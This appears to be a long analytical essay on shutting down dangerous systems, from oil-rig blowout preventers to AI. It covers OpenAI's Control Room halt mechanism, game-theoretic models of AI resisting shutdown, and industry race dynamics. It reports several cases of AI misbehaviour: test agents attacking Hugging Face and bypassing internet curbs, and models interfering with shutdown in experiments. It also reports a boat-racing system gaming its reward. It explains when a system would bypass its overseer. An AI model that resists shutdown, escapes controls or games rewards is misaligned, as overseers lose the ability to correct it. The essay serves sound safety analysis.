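The right to stop work was of little use to people who believed the well was safe. A worker with doubts would also have had to contradict senior colleagues, at some cost to a client whose project was already late. After a refinery fire in 2012, California tried to make speaking up easier. Its refinery rule lets any employee recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit, who has the authority to order one immediately.

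### How often shutdown devices fail

As a last resort, the rig also had a blowout preventer on the seabed, about 1,500 metres down. This stack of valves included a pair of blades that could cut the drill pipe and seal the well. After the explosions, a supervisor pressed the button that should have closed the blades and released the rig. The panel indicated that it had accepted the command, but the rig stayed attached.

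On the Deepwater Horizon, an automatic backup was designed to close the blowout preventer's blades if the rig lost contact with the preventer. The backup had two control units in case one failed. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that workers had wired both incorrectly. One had a dead battery, and the other probably worked only because a second fault happened to cancel out the wiring error. The blades then closed, but pressure in the well had already bent the pipe out of position, so they could not cut it cleanly or seal the well.

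Engineers rate a shutdown device by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when someone needs it. Suppose a valve sticks on average once in 50 years, and nobody can tell until it has to close. The owner tests it once a year. A valve that sticks between tests will stay stuck for half a year on average before the owner finds out, so the probability of failure on demand is about

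1/50 × 1/2 = 1/100.

If the pressure becomes dangerous once every ten years, the valve will fail to prevent an accident about once in 1,000 years.

A second valve seems to make the plant far safer. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are stuck is roughly 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. But suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both valves, such as a bad batch of parts or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Then the chance that both fail is about

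(1/10 × 1/100) + (9/10 × 1/100)² ≈ 1/925.

This probability is nearly eleven times what simple multiplication gives, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A third valve with the same weakness would hardly help. Testing a single valve every month would cut its probability of failure to 1/50 × 1/24, or 1 in 1,200, so one valve with monthly tests is safer than two with yearly tests if the tests find every fault.

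Blowout preventers have failed much more often than 1 time in 100. A study by the Norwegian firm DNV for Transocean, reported by *The New York Times* in June 2010, found 11 cases in which crews on deepwater rigs had lost control of a well and then used the preventer. It worked in six, a failure rate of 45%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 77%. The study counted only emergencies in which the crew had already lost control, so it is weak evidence of how preventers perform in routine use, but such emergencies are what a last resort is for. A preventer may pass its tests with a straight pipe and a quiet well and still fail when the pipe is bent and the well is erupting.

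A shutdown system can also be attacked. In 2017 investigators found malware at a Saudi petrochemical plant that was meant to reprogram the safety controllers. The plant's operators discovered it because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### What stopped 1,213 harmful AI systems

Perez studied what happens when AI systems cause harm, using 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported cases. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each incident separately under rules he had fixed beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

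In the other 241 cases, the most common reason was a company's own decision to stop its system, with 76 cases. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016 after it produced racist messages. Government agencies stopped 58 systems, courts 41, and companies that supplied hosting or other infrastructure 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system stopped only 32. Companies chose to stop their own products in about 6% of all incidents.

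Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal power to order it or the technology to carry it out was missing. Which of the two was missing depended heavily on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Legal power missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
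| Economic, such as fraud | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal, such as biased risk scores | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational, such as fake images | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For systems that acted on their own over several steps, the technology was missing in 30 cases out of 35.

The database contains only what people reported, so a halt that quietly prevented an accident would probably not appear in it. The 80% figure therefore overstates how often halts fail, perhaps by a lot. The count also depends on how a stop is defined. Perez did not count a stop when a shopping centre withdrew its security robots within days of one running into a small child, because the harm was already complete. He did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving car tests after one of the cars killed a pedestrian, though it is hard to see how that case differs.

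The machine classification adds more uncertainty. The two models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped a system, but only about 60% of the time on what could have stopped it. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the classification of five. He has no measure of agreement on whether the law or the technology was missing. He also decided in advance to treat fake images and similar material on online platforms as a legal gap, which raises the legal share in the first three rows of the table.

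The result for physical harm and independent systems doesn't depend on that decision and is more relevant to catastrophic risk, but it comes from few cases. Only six of the 30 independent systems with missing technology were software agents, while 23 were vehicles or robots. Of the 51 physical harms for which the technology was missing, 18 involved chatbots, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. The study is good evidence that harmful products usually keep running, but much weaker evidence about how a company would halt a dangerous agent.

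### Hugging Face in July 2026

One of the best-known halts of dangerous agents came from outside the company running them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents with some safeguards reduced, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI found out four days later that the agents were its own.

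OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced it on the 16th, and on the 20th OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. So the four days apparently run from the announcement, and OpenAI made the discovery a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI owned the models, ran the test and could have ended it without asking anyone, which is nearly everything a company needs under the theory of ownership. But it didn't know there was anything to stop. Hugging Face had the evidence but no authority over OpenAI's machines, so it could only defend its own. A smaller victim with no security team might not have noticed at all. If agents carried identification that a victim could read, Hugging Face would have known whom to call, though an agent hiding its activities might remove the identification.

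OpenAI responded by halting work already running. In an August account of its safeguards, it said it had immediately paused the use of its most advanced models on research machines for certain kinds of work, including runs that could execute code. It also aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, TechSpot reports. The September alert arrived well within that target, but the run continued for hours.

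### Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that addresses the steps that went wrong in September. Every research job now needs an identification number. Each time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Either a researcher or the monitoring system, which is itself an AI model, can order a halt. Control Room then refuses all further requests from the job.

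OpenAI says that a halt takes at most 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. During a 35-second delay, 700 agents can do nearly seven hours of work between them.

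Control Room doesn't rely on the research job to shut itself down, so a bug in the job's code can't block the halt. If Control Room itself breaks, the models reject every request until it is working again. The blowout preventer lacked this protection because it needed a working battery to close.

The job's own program may keep running after the halt, but it can get nothing more from the model through the controlled system. In Perez's terms, OpenAI has halted the servers that run the model, but commands already issued may still take effect. The halt also covers only software that checks with Control Room. OpenAI says it continually searches for software that could bypass this check, its equivalent of testing the valve.

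OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or said how often it has halted a job or how many of those halts were false alarms. By the testing rule described earlier, OpenAI would need about 300 realistic drills without a failure to show with 95% confidence that Control Room fails less than once in 100 attempts. Even if every attempted halt succeeds, a monitor that detects nine in ten dangerous jobs limits the system to automatically halting at most nine in ten.

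Control Room covers training, testing and data processing inside OpenAI. Raj reports that OpenAI runs the models its customers use on separate, more centralised systems, which already have their own way to take a model offline.

A month before the announcement, Perez wrote that none of the leading developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. He compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with an older and broader standard from Microsoft. The three frameworks set conditions for delaying development or withholding a model. In its standard, Microsoft asks developers to explain when and how people should interrupt a system, but does not require them to build the means of doing so.

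Control Room does not overturn Perez's finding, because it is a tool and he was writing about rules. OpenAI can now halt a research job quickly, but it has not published a rule for when it must. The finding would mislead as a description of what companies can do, since OpenAI had already halted running work in August. It is also less certain for OpenAI than for the other companies, because Perez's comparison leaves out OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says that this framework and the one he examined together describe its practices.

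In September, OpenAI's staff could have shut the run down at any time, but they lost two and a half hours because they had no rule to follow and weren't sure that they should. A written rule that the reviewer must halt any run that reaches the internet might have saved more time than Control Room's software.

### Starting again

A halt gives a company time to find out what went wrong, but every day costs money, so pressure to restart begins at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fairly careful restart. Employees had been trying out an internal model built for very long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing. It then restored limited access.

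After the September incident, OpenAI said it would restart training only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing its defences again by attacking them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It would not resume training the model involved at all, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

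Conditions like these are useful because a repair can seem complete when it is not. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. But OpenAI both wrote the conditions and decided when it had met them, whereas a pilot doesn't decide when an aircraft grounded by a regulator is fit to fly.

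### Customers who depend on the system

Halting a model in public use interrupts everyone who relies on it, whereas halting one research job wastes some computing time. Accidental outages give some idea of the disruption. On 10 June 2025 a routine software update cut some of OpenAI's machines off from the network. At the worst point about 35% of requests to ChatGPT failed, and full recovery took 13 hours, according to OpenAI's incident report. A company that deliberately halts a large service should therefore not assume that it can fully restore it within minutes.

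The harm from such failures has been modest so far. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, judged that an outage in July had not disrupted critical infrastructure, though an AI system wrote the entry. The harm will grow as customers give agents more work that nobody else is ready to take over, such as scheduling hospital staff or balancing a power grid.

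Suppose that halting a service would cost the company $100 million and its customers $900 million, and that the system might otherwise do $10 trillion of harm. Society should want a halt if the chance of that harm is above 1 in 10,000. A company that can lose at most $100 billion will order a halt only if the chance is above 1 in 1,000. If its contracts also make it pay for the customers' losses, the chance has to be above 1 in 100. Customers want contracts that penalize interruptions, but such contracts could make a company wait until the chance of harm is a hundred times the level that would justify a halt.

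A contract could excuse halts that the company orders in good faith for safety. Engineers can make halts less disruptive by switching customers to an older model, or by removing an agent's access to tools while it continues to answer questions. Customers can keep staff who know how to do the work by hand. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Both requirements make sense. An operator may hesitate to order a halt that will leave a hospital without a working system, just as a refinery operator hesitates to close a valve too fast, because the halt itself can cause harm.

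### Copies the company cannot reach

A company that runs its models only on servers it controls can withdraw them from everyone at once, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after a government order. This works because customers send requests to the company and never hold the model, which is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has that file and enough computers can run the model.

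Thieves might steal a model's weights, or the company might publish them. Meta and several Chinese companies have released the weights of some of their models for others to use and adapt. A company that has published its weights may still own the copyright and the brand, but it has lost the power to exclude others, which is what Hart and Moore meant by ownership. The shutdown requirement in the vetoed California bill reflected this limit by covering only the copies and modified versions under the developer's control.

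Even a company that wants to delete every copy of a model will struggle to confirm that it has succeeded, because people can copy weights quickly and further training can make a modified version hard to recognise. In 2021 the American consumer regulator ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The regulator had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. Everalbum at least knew where its models were. If a company publishes a model and later discovers a dangerous ability in it, the company can quickly take down the download page, but the copies people have already downloaded will still work.

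## When the system itself resists being shut down

Tallarita warns about AI systems that might cause their own shutdown controls to fail, whereas an oil well does nothing to make a technician miswire its blowout preventer. In his argument, as Matteo Gatti explains it in a review for Jotwell, corporate governance relies on residual control rights as its main safeguard against unforeseen events. Tallarita doubts that this safeguard will work for AI, because a company that has lost control of a system will have a hard time turning it off. By then, according to Board Agenda, he thinks it will be too late for even a safety-minded board to "pull the plug".

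The warning depends on two claims. The first, that a right of control is worth little if the asset can act against it, follows fairly directly from the theory of ownership. The second, that an AI system might act against it, is much more disputed.

### The premise that fails

Ownership determines who has the authority to order a shutdown, and the theory assumes that the machine will then stop. Under the theory, the machine can break down but cannot act in response to the owner's decision.

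The law has relied on the same premise, as Perez points out. A train resists its brakes only through momentum. When a machine seems to cheat, people are responsible. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in emissions tests because the company had programmed them to, and an American court sentenced two people to prison for their part in the scheme, but the threat of prison cannot deter an AI system.

If an asset can act against its owner's decision, the owner keeps the right to decide but may lose the ability to carry the decision out. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right "formal authority" and the ability "real authority." OpenAI's directors had formal authority without real authority in November 2023, but the opponents they lost to were people, who wanted jobs and shares and could negotiate.

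Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this distinction to AI. They start by comparing training an AI system to writing a contract. Designers often train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour. Like a contract, the rule leaves things out, because designers can't foresee every situation and don't know how to turn some goals into a score. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes AI agents more generally as optimisers whose designers cannot be sure what they are optimising.

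A company with an AI system has to worry about gaps in both its contracts and the system's reward function. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, the owner has the right to decide what to do. When the reward function doesn't cover one, the system acts before the owner finds out, and she can correct it afterwards only if it doesn't resist.

Human workers usually fill gaps in their contracts sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a woman whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases, because she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. An employee also normally stops work when a manager tells her to, and companies hardly notice how much they depend on this. Nobody could list all the norms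 she follows, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will have to learn to consult laws and customs as she does.

A faulty reward function does not by itself make a system uncontrollable, since anyone could have switched off the boat race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if it merely pursues a reward that differs from what people want, and strongly strategic if it could rewrite its own rewards, manipulate people or evade shutdown. In 2018 they did not know whether strongly strategic systems would ever exist. Tallarita's warning is about a strongly strategic system, so it depends on some reason why a system would resist shutdown.

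### Why a system might resist

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the usual reason why a system might resist shutdown: it is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running. As Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A coffee robot wouldn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, but it would need to plan ahead, represent the fact that someone could switch it off, and have some means of preventing that. A chess program has a goal but doesn't resist being switched off, because its calculations cover only the board.

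Nate Soares and colleagues described the opposite property, corrigibility, in 2015. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out their four requirements. A corrigible system

- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

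One approach is to reward a system for being shut down, to make up for what it loses by not finishing its job. Suppose finishing the job scores 10 and being shut down would otherwise score 0. If the designers award 9 points for a shutdown, the system still scores higher by disabling its switch. If they award 11, it scores higher by pressing the switch itself. At exactly 10 it has no reason to do either, but also no reason to keep the switch working. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), this kind of indifference was the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve.

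A system may also learn to resist from experience. Perez summarises research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on systems that learn by trial and error. If operators keep interrupting such a system, it may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the button, or to seek them. Only some learning algorithms are free of this problem.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a system that would benefit from leaving its off switch alone. In their game, a robot's only goal is to do what a human wants, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

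Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that an act is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20.

| What the robot does | Result if the act is good | Result if the act is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect overseer | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defers to an overseer who errs a fifth of the time | 8 | −4 | 3.2 |

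The robot does best by deferring, even to the fallible overseer, because her decision gives it information about whether the act is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the act could be good or bad. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no such reason to defer.

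Now suppose the robot is certain that the act is worth +10. Deferring to the overseer is worth only 8, because she will wrongly block the act a fifth of the time, so the robot bypasses the switch. It would also do so if a design mistake had made it certain of the +10 when the act was really worth −20.

The robot doesn't have to be certain. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the act is good, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it isn't, and e the overseer's error rate. Bypassing her is better, by the robot's estimate, if

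p · e · G > (1 − p) · (1 − e) · L.

The left side is the average value of the good acts she would block, and the right side is the average harm from the bad acts she would block. With the numbers above, the robot bypasses her once p exceeds 8/9, or about 89%.

A tail risk can make the problem worse. Suppose an act is worth 10, but the robot puts the chance that it will instead do 100,000 of harm at 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the overseer wrongly blocks a fifth of good acts and stops four-fifths of catastrophes. The robot then expects asking her to lose about 2 in blocked benefits and prevent 0.8 in harm, so it acts without asking. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, asking would prevent an expected 8 in harm, and the robot should have deferred. A robot that underestimates a rare danger this much will expect to gain by bypassing the overseer, even if she would stop every catastrophe.

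A flat error rate keeps the arithmetic simple, but the overseer in the original paper makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer in important cases. Bypassing a human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give her an off switch. The danger for a company is a system that overrides its safety staff when they are right.

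*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot with a fallible overseer will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain will defer so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful. For example, few companies would pay for an assistant that asks permission before every keystroke, even though it is safe.

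The game also starts with a robot that engineers have designed to serve human wishes. The game explains why such a robot would accept oversight, but engineers don't yet know how to make sure that training a large AI model produces one.

### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems suggesting that these requirements conflict for agents whose preferences meet some seemingly modest conditions.

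His first theorem concerns an agent that can influence the button. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press it if the agent leaves it alone, and that the agent can lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If running on is worth 10 to the agent and being shut down is worth 0, then leaving the button alone is worth 5, guarding it is worth 9 and pressing it is worth 1. Thornley proved that an agent that prefers running on will reliably prevent the pressing, and one that prefers shutdown will reliably cause it. By Thorstad's account, the theorem makes six assumptions:

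- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options it has.
- If it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between results that it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting what it will choose later and working backwards.
- It cares about what happens as a result of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

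The other two theorems connect this behaviour to qualities that make an agent useful, which Perez describes as discrimination among options and patience over time. An agent that can rank any two outcomes will seldom be exactly indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run, because a tiny improvement to either would break the tie. So it will usually have some reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

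A patient agent will disable the button even if this reduces its reward at first. Suppose that disabling the button reduces the agent's reward by 5 today, and that each later day of running is worth 1. If the agent gives each day half the weight of the day before, all the later days together are worth only 1 to it, and it leaves the button alone. If it gives each day 99% of the weight of the day before, they are worth 99, and it disables the button.

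Thornley describes a trade-off between a system's usefulness and its willingness to be shut down. A company wants a system that can tell a good plan from a slightly better one and can work towards a result months away, but both abilities strengthen the system's reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Such an agent would still give up only so much to interfere, and Thornley leaves open whether interfering could always be made to require a greater sacrifice. That depends partly on engineers, who can put the button somewhere very hard for the system to reach.

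### Remedies and their price

A finite penalty cannot guarantee that a system will obey a stop command. If the penalty for ignoring the command is a million points, the system will still ignore it for a task worth two million. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues proved that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward, which an ordinary utility scale cannot express. They would therefore give the stop command lexical priority, so that the system compares its options by obedience first and considers everything else only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only if the first letters match.

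A system like this stops in the middle of a task. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the interruption, and a chemical plant may not if its controller suddenly stops. The system must also correctly identify who has authority over it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

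Giving obedience to shutdown commands absolute priority can also keep the system from doing its tasks, because it may spend all its time making tiny reductions in the chance that it disobeys. Designers could apply the priority only after a command arrives, but then the priority would not stop the system from blocking the command beforehand.

Thornley's remedy drops the requirement that an agent be able to rank every pair of outcomes. His agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It has no preference between running for two hours and running for five, and a small improvement to one does not create a preference. Similarly, someone torn between careers in law and music will not usually choose law just because the firm offers another $100.

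Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained small agents in this way. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button to make the game last longer. The researchers measured an agent's usefulness by comparing its coins with the most it could have expected to collect in a game of that length. They measured its neutrality about the length by

−Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the chance that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, this equals 1 if the agent makes them equally likely and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The trained agents did nearly as well as possible on both measures.

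Thorstad objects that this kind of usefulness leaves out much of what people want from a system. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100. An ordinary agent will collect 100, but a perfectly neutral one will play the short game half the time and average about 50. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. It matters more for a robot that has to recharge itself to finish a job than for a system whose running time the company is willing to set, since the company can start a longer game.

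*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving a system the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. Designers would place the system inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button between them. They would make the outer sandbox as strong as possible, but the inner one only strong enough to hold a system that did not worry them. A weak system would do its work because it could not reach the button, while a dangerously capable one would break out of the inner sandbox and shut itself down.

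Designers could set up a public website that shuts the system down as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the system the address. If the system gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into visiting websites, it could use that ability to shut itself down. The scheme's advantage over most others is that nobody has to notice the danger or decide to act.

Conitzer acknowledges that the system might do great damage in order to shut itself down, or first create other AI systems to make sure the shutdown succeeded. Designers might also overlook a dangerous ability that did not help the system escape the inner sandbox. Even if everything worked, the company would lose the system just as it became most capable, perhaps after customers had come to depend on it. The safety valve would end that run without giving the company a reason to leave the system off, so the company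 would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. If it kept doing this, it would eventually build a system able to escape the outer sandbox too.

### Whether shutdown would really be hard

Thorstad thinks these arguments fall well short of showing that people could not shut down a dangerous system. He asks a narrower question than Thornley does, which is whether it is hard to design a competent system that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe.

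Omohundro's argument shows that survival helps a system achieve many goals when each is considered alone. But a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and these may outweigh its reasons to keep running. A catastrophe would also hinder many goals, such as fetching coffee for people, which requires that people survive.

Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's first theorem is that it leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request could likewise change a system's choice, partly because the request is evidence that running on is dangerous. Suppose that running on is worth 10, and that the system puts the chance of a catastrophe worth −10,000 at 1 in 10,000. Running on then has an average value of about 9. If an urgent request raises the system's estimate to 1 in 100,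 the average falls to about −90, and the system does better to shut down. The system may also object to disobedience itself, which would make the theorem's last assumption false.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár gave a different argument for expecting systems to resist shutdown. They assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. Suppose that, in a new situation, it can either shut down or move to any of nine other states, and that it could keep returning to whichever state it chose. If the system is patient enough, then for every set of rewards that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the nine states gives an equally likely set that favours staying on. The chance that the system favours shutdown is therefore at most one in ten.

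Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they have learned what theft is. AI models also generalise from familiar cases to new ones, though imperfectly, so a model that has complied with enough shutdown requests may well comply with an unfamiliar one. Thorstad seems right that this result adds little reason to worry.

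In controlled experiments, some leading models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, occasionally even when told to allow it. Unclear instructions or a strong push to finish the task may explain much of this behaviour, and the models may sometimes have detected that they were being tested.

Thorstad also warns that developers who expect resistance may accept remedies that make their systems much less useful. If he is right, they may be solving a problem they do not have.

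His objections succeed against anyone who treats the theorems as proof that dangerous systems will resist shutdown, but they are less reassuring for a company deciding whether to depend on a system's cooperation. A shutdown request works as evidence that the system should stop only if the system gives weight to human judgement. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of its goal gives the overseer's judgement no weight, and a faulty reward function could produce such a robot.

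The systems in a position to cause a catastrophe are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose that one system in 100 is indifferent to human wishes, and that one in ten of these gets into such a position, compared with one in 10,000 of the rest. Then about 91% of the systems in that position are indifferent. Thorstad remarks that his dog disobeys him but will not eat him. The same is true of most dogs, but a dog that is already attacking someone is much less likely than most to let go when told.

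A company would also find it hard to establish that a system will cooperate. By the testing rule described earlier, a system that has obeyed a thousand requests could still refuse as many as 3 in 1,000, and its responses to ordinary requests may reveal little about how it would respond to one that mattered. Thorstad wants more evidence before anyone concludes that shutdown will be difficult, and a company that relies on shutdown being easy should want at least as much evidence that it is.

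### Controls that do not need the system's cooperation

Tallarita's warning applies most strongly to a company that waits until a system is running and dangerous before using its rights. Before the system starts running and could resist, the company can use those same rights to decide whether to build it, what to connect it to and which permissions to give it.

Even a running model can act only through other software. Perez stresses that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. An attempt by the model to resist shutdown likewise has no effect unless some program carries it out. That program is ordinary software, so the company can halt it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection. OpenAI's Control Room uses a similar separation, blocking further requests without needing the research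 job's cooperation.

This protection disappears if the system can change the program, obtain new passwords or persuade an employee to restore its access. The control therefore has to be where the system cannot alter it. Perez cites a standard catalogue of software risks that lists "excessive agency", meaning more permission or autonomy than a task requires. The recommended precautions are to grant only the permissions the task needs and to require human approval before consequential actions.

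Railways limit a train's speed so that it can stop within a safe distance. Similarly, a company should limit an agent's access according to how long it takes to halt the agent. If that takes 35 seconds, the agent should not have access to anything it could wreck in 10 seconds.

The company also needs evidence free of the system's influence. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a highly strategic system's incentives may affect whether it shares the information people need to use an off switch. They consider judging its goals by how willingly it asks for human input. A system should lose more from being corrected if its goals are further from what people want, so willingness to ask could be a good sign. But they note that a system could ask often about harmless choices and never about important ones. Logs that the system cannot edit would be better evidence than the number of times it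 asks for help.

These precautions avoid some of the drawbacks that worry Thorstad, because they do not require designers to give a system strange preferences. But an agent that has to wait for approval will finish less work, and one without access to the internet or a company's payment system cannot do some jobs at all. The company has to accept these limits before anything has gone wrong, while its competitors may be offering customers an agent with fewer restrictions.

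## Whether competing companies can hold each other back

A company that restricts its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a company that stops work altogether may lose far more. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise of a unilateral pause, in which it would stop while its competitors continued. It still wants the whole industry to slow down. A simple game shows how competitors can all want a slowdown and keep going anyway.

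### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are building similar AI systems, and each must continue or pause. Each would lose D in a catastrophe, whichever company caused it. D covers everything the people in charge would mind losing, including the company's value, their own lives and, if they care about strangers, other people's lives. All amounts are illustrative and in billions of dollars.

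| Situation of the company | Profit | Chance of a catastrophe | Value if D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies continue | 50 | 10% | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Both companies pause | 45 | 1% | 45 − 2 = 43 |
| It continues while the other pauses | 90 | 6% | 90 − 12 = 78 |
| It pauses while the other continues | 5 | 6% | 5 − 12 = −7 |

If its competitor continues, a company gets 30 by continuing and −7 by pausing. If its competitor pauses, it gets 78 by continuing and 43 by pausing. Each company does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue and get 30, although both would get 43 if they paused together.

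A larger D changes the result. A company will stick to a joint pause if

45 − 0.01D > 90 − 0.06D,

which means D > 900. It will pause even while its competitor continues if

5 − 0.06D > 50 − 0.10D,

which means D > 1,125.

| D | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below about 56 | Both continue, and both prefer that to a joint pause |
| 56 to 900 | Both continue, though both would prefer a joint pause |
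| 900 to 1,125 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise continues |
| Above 1,125 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

Between 900 and 1,125, the companies only have to convince each other that they will pause. Below 900, promises are not enough, because a company does better by continuing even if it believes its competitor will pause.

The company in the earlier example had $100 billion of assets. If its owners care only about money, D can't be more than 100 for them, even if the catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion. Two such companies would race. If each counted the full $10 trillion loss, D would be 10,000 and both would stop at once.

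Part of the dispute about pausing is therefore about how large D is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this prediction. Even if he is right, most of that damage would fall on other people, so D might still be far below 900 for the company responsible. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone will put D far above 1,125 and wonder why anyone who shares this fear keeps working.

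A company that pauses alone may hardly reduce the danger. In the game, a lone pause cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 6%. If the competitor would probably cause the same catastrophe anyway, so that the pause cut the chance only to 9%, a company would pause alone only if D exceeded 4,500.

The game also assumes a pause long enough to lose most of the market, but real pauses have been much shorter. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its six-week training delay became news, though index funds had to buy the stock that day. A longer delay seems to have hurt Anthropic more. Amodei has said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

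### Why a close race is more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be, instead of only whether to pause. Each team has a skill level and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its system works safely with a probability equal to its s, and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If the system is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams would hate to see one another win.

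Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake by choosing a level of safety just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what it can expect to get. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. So the follower will stay behind only if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

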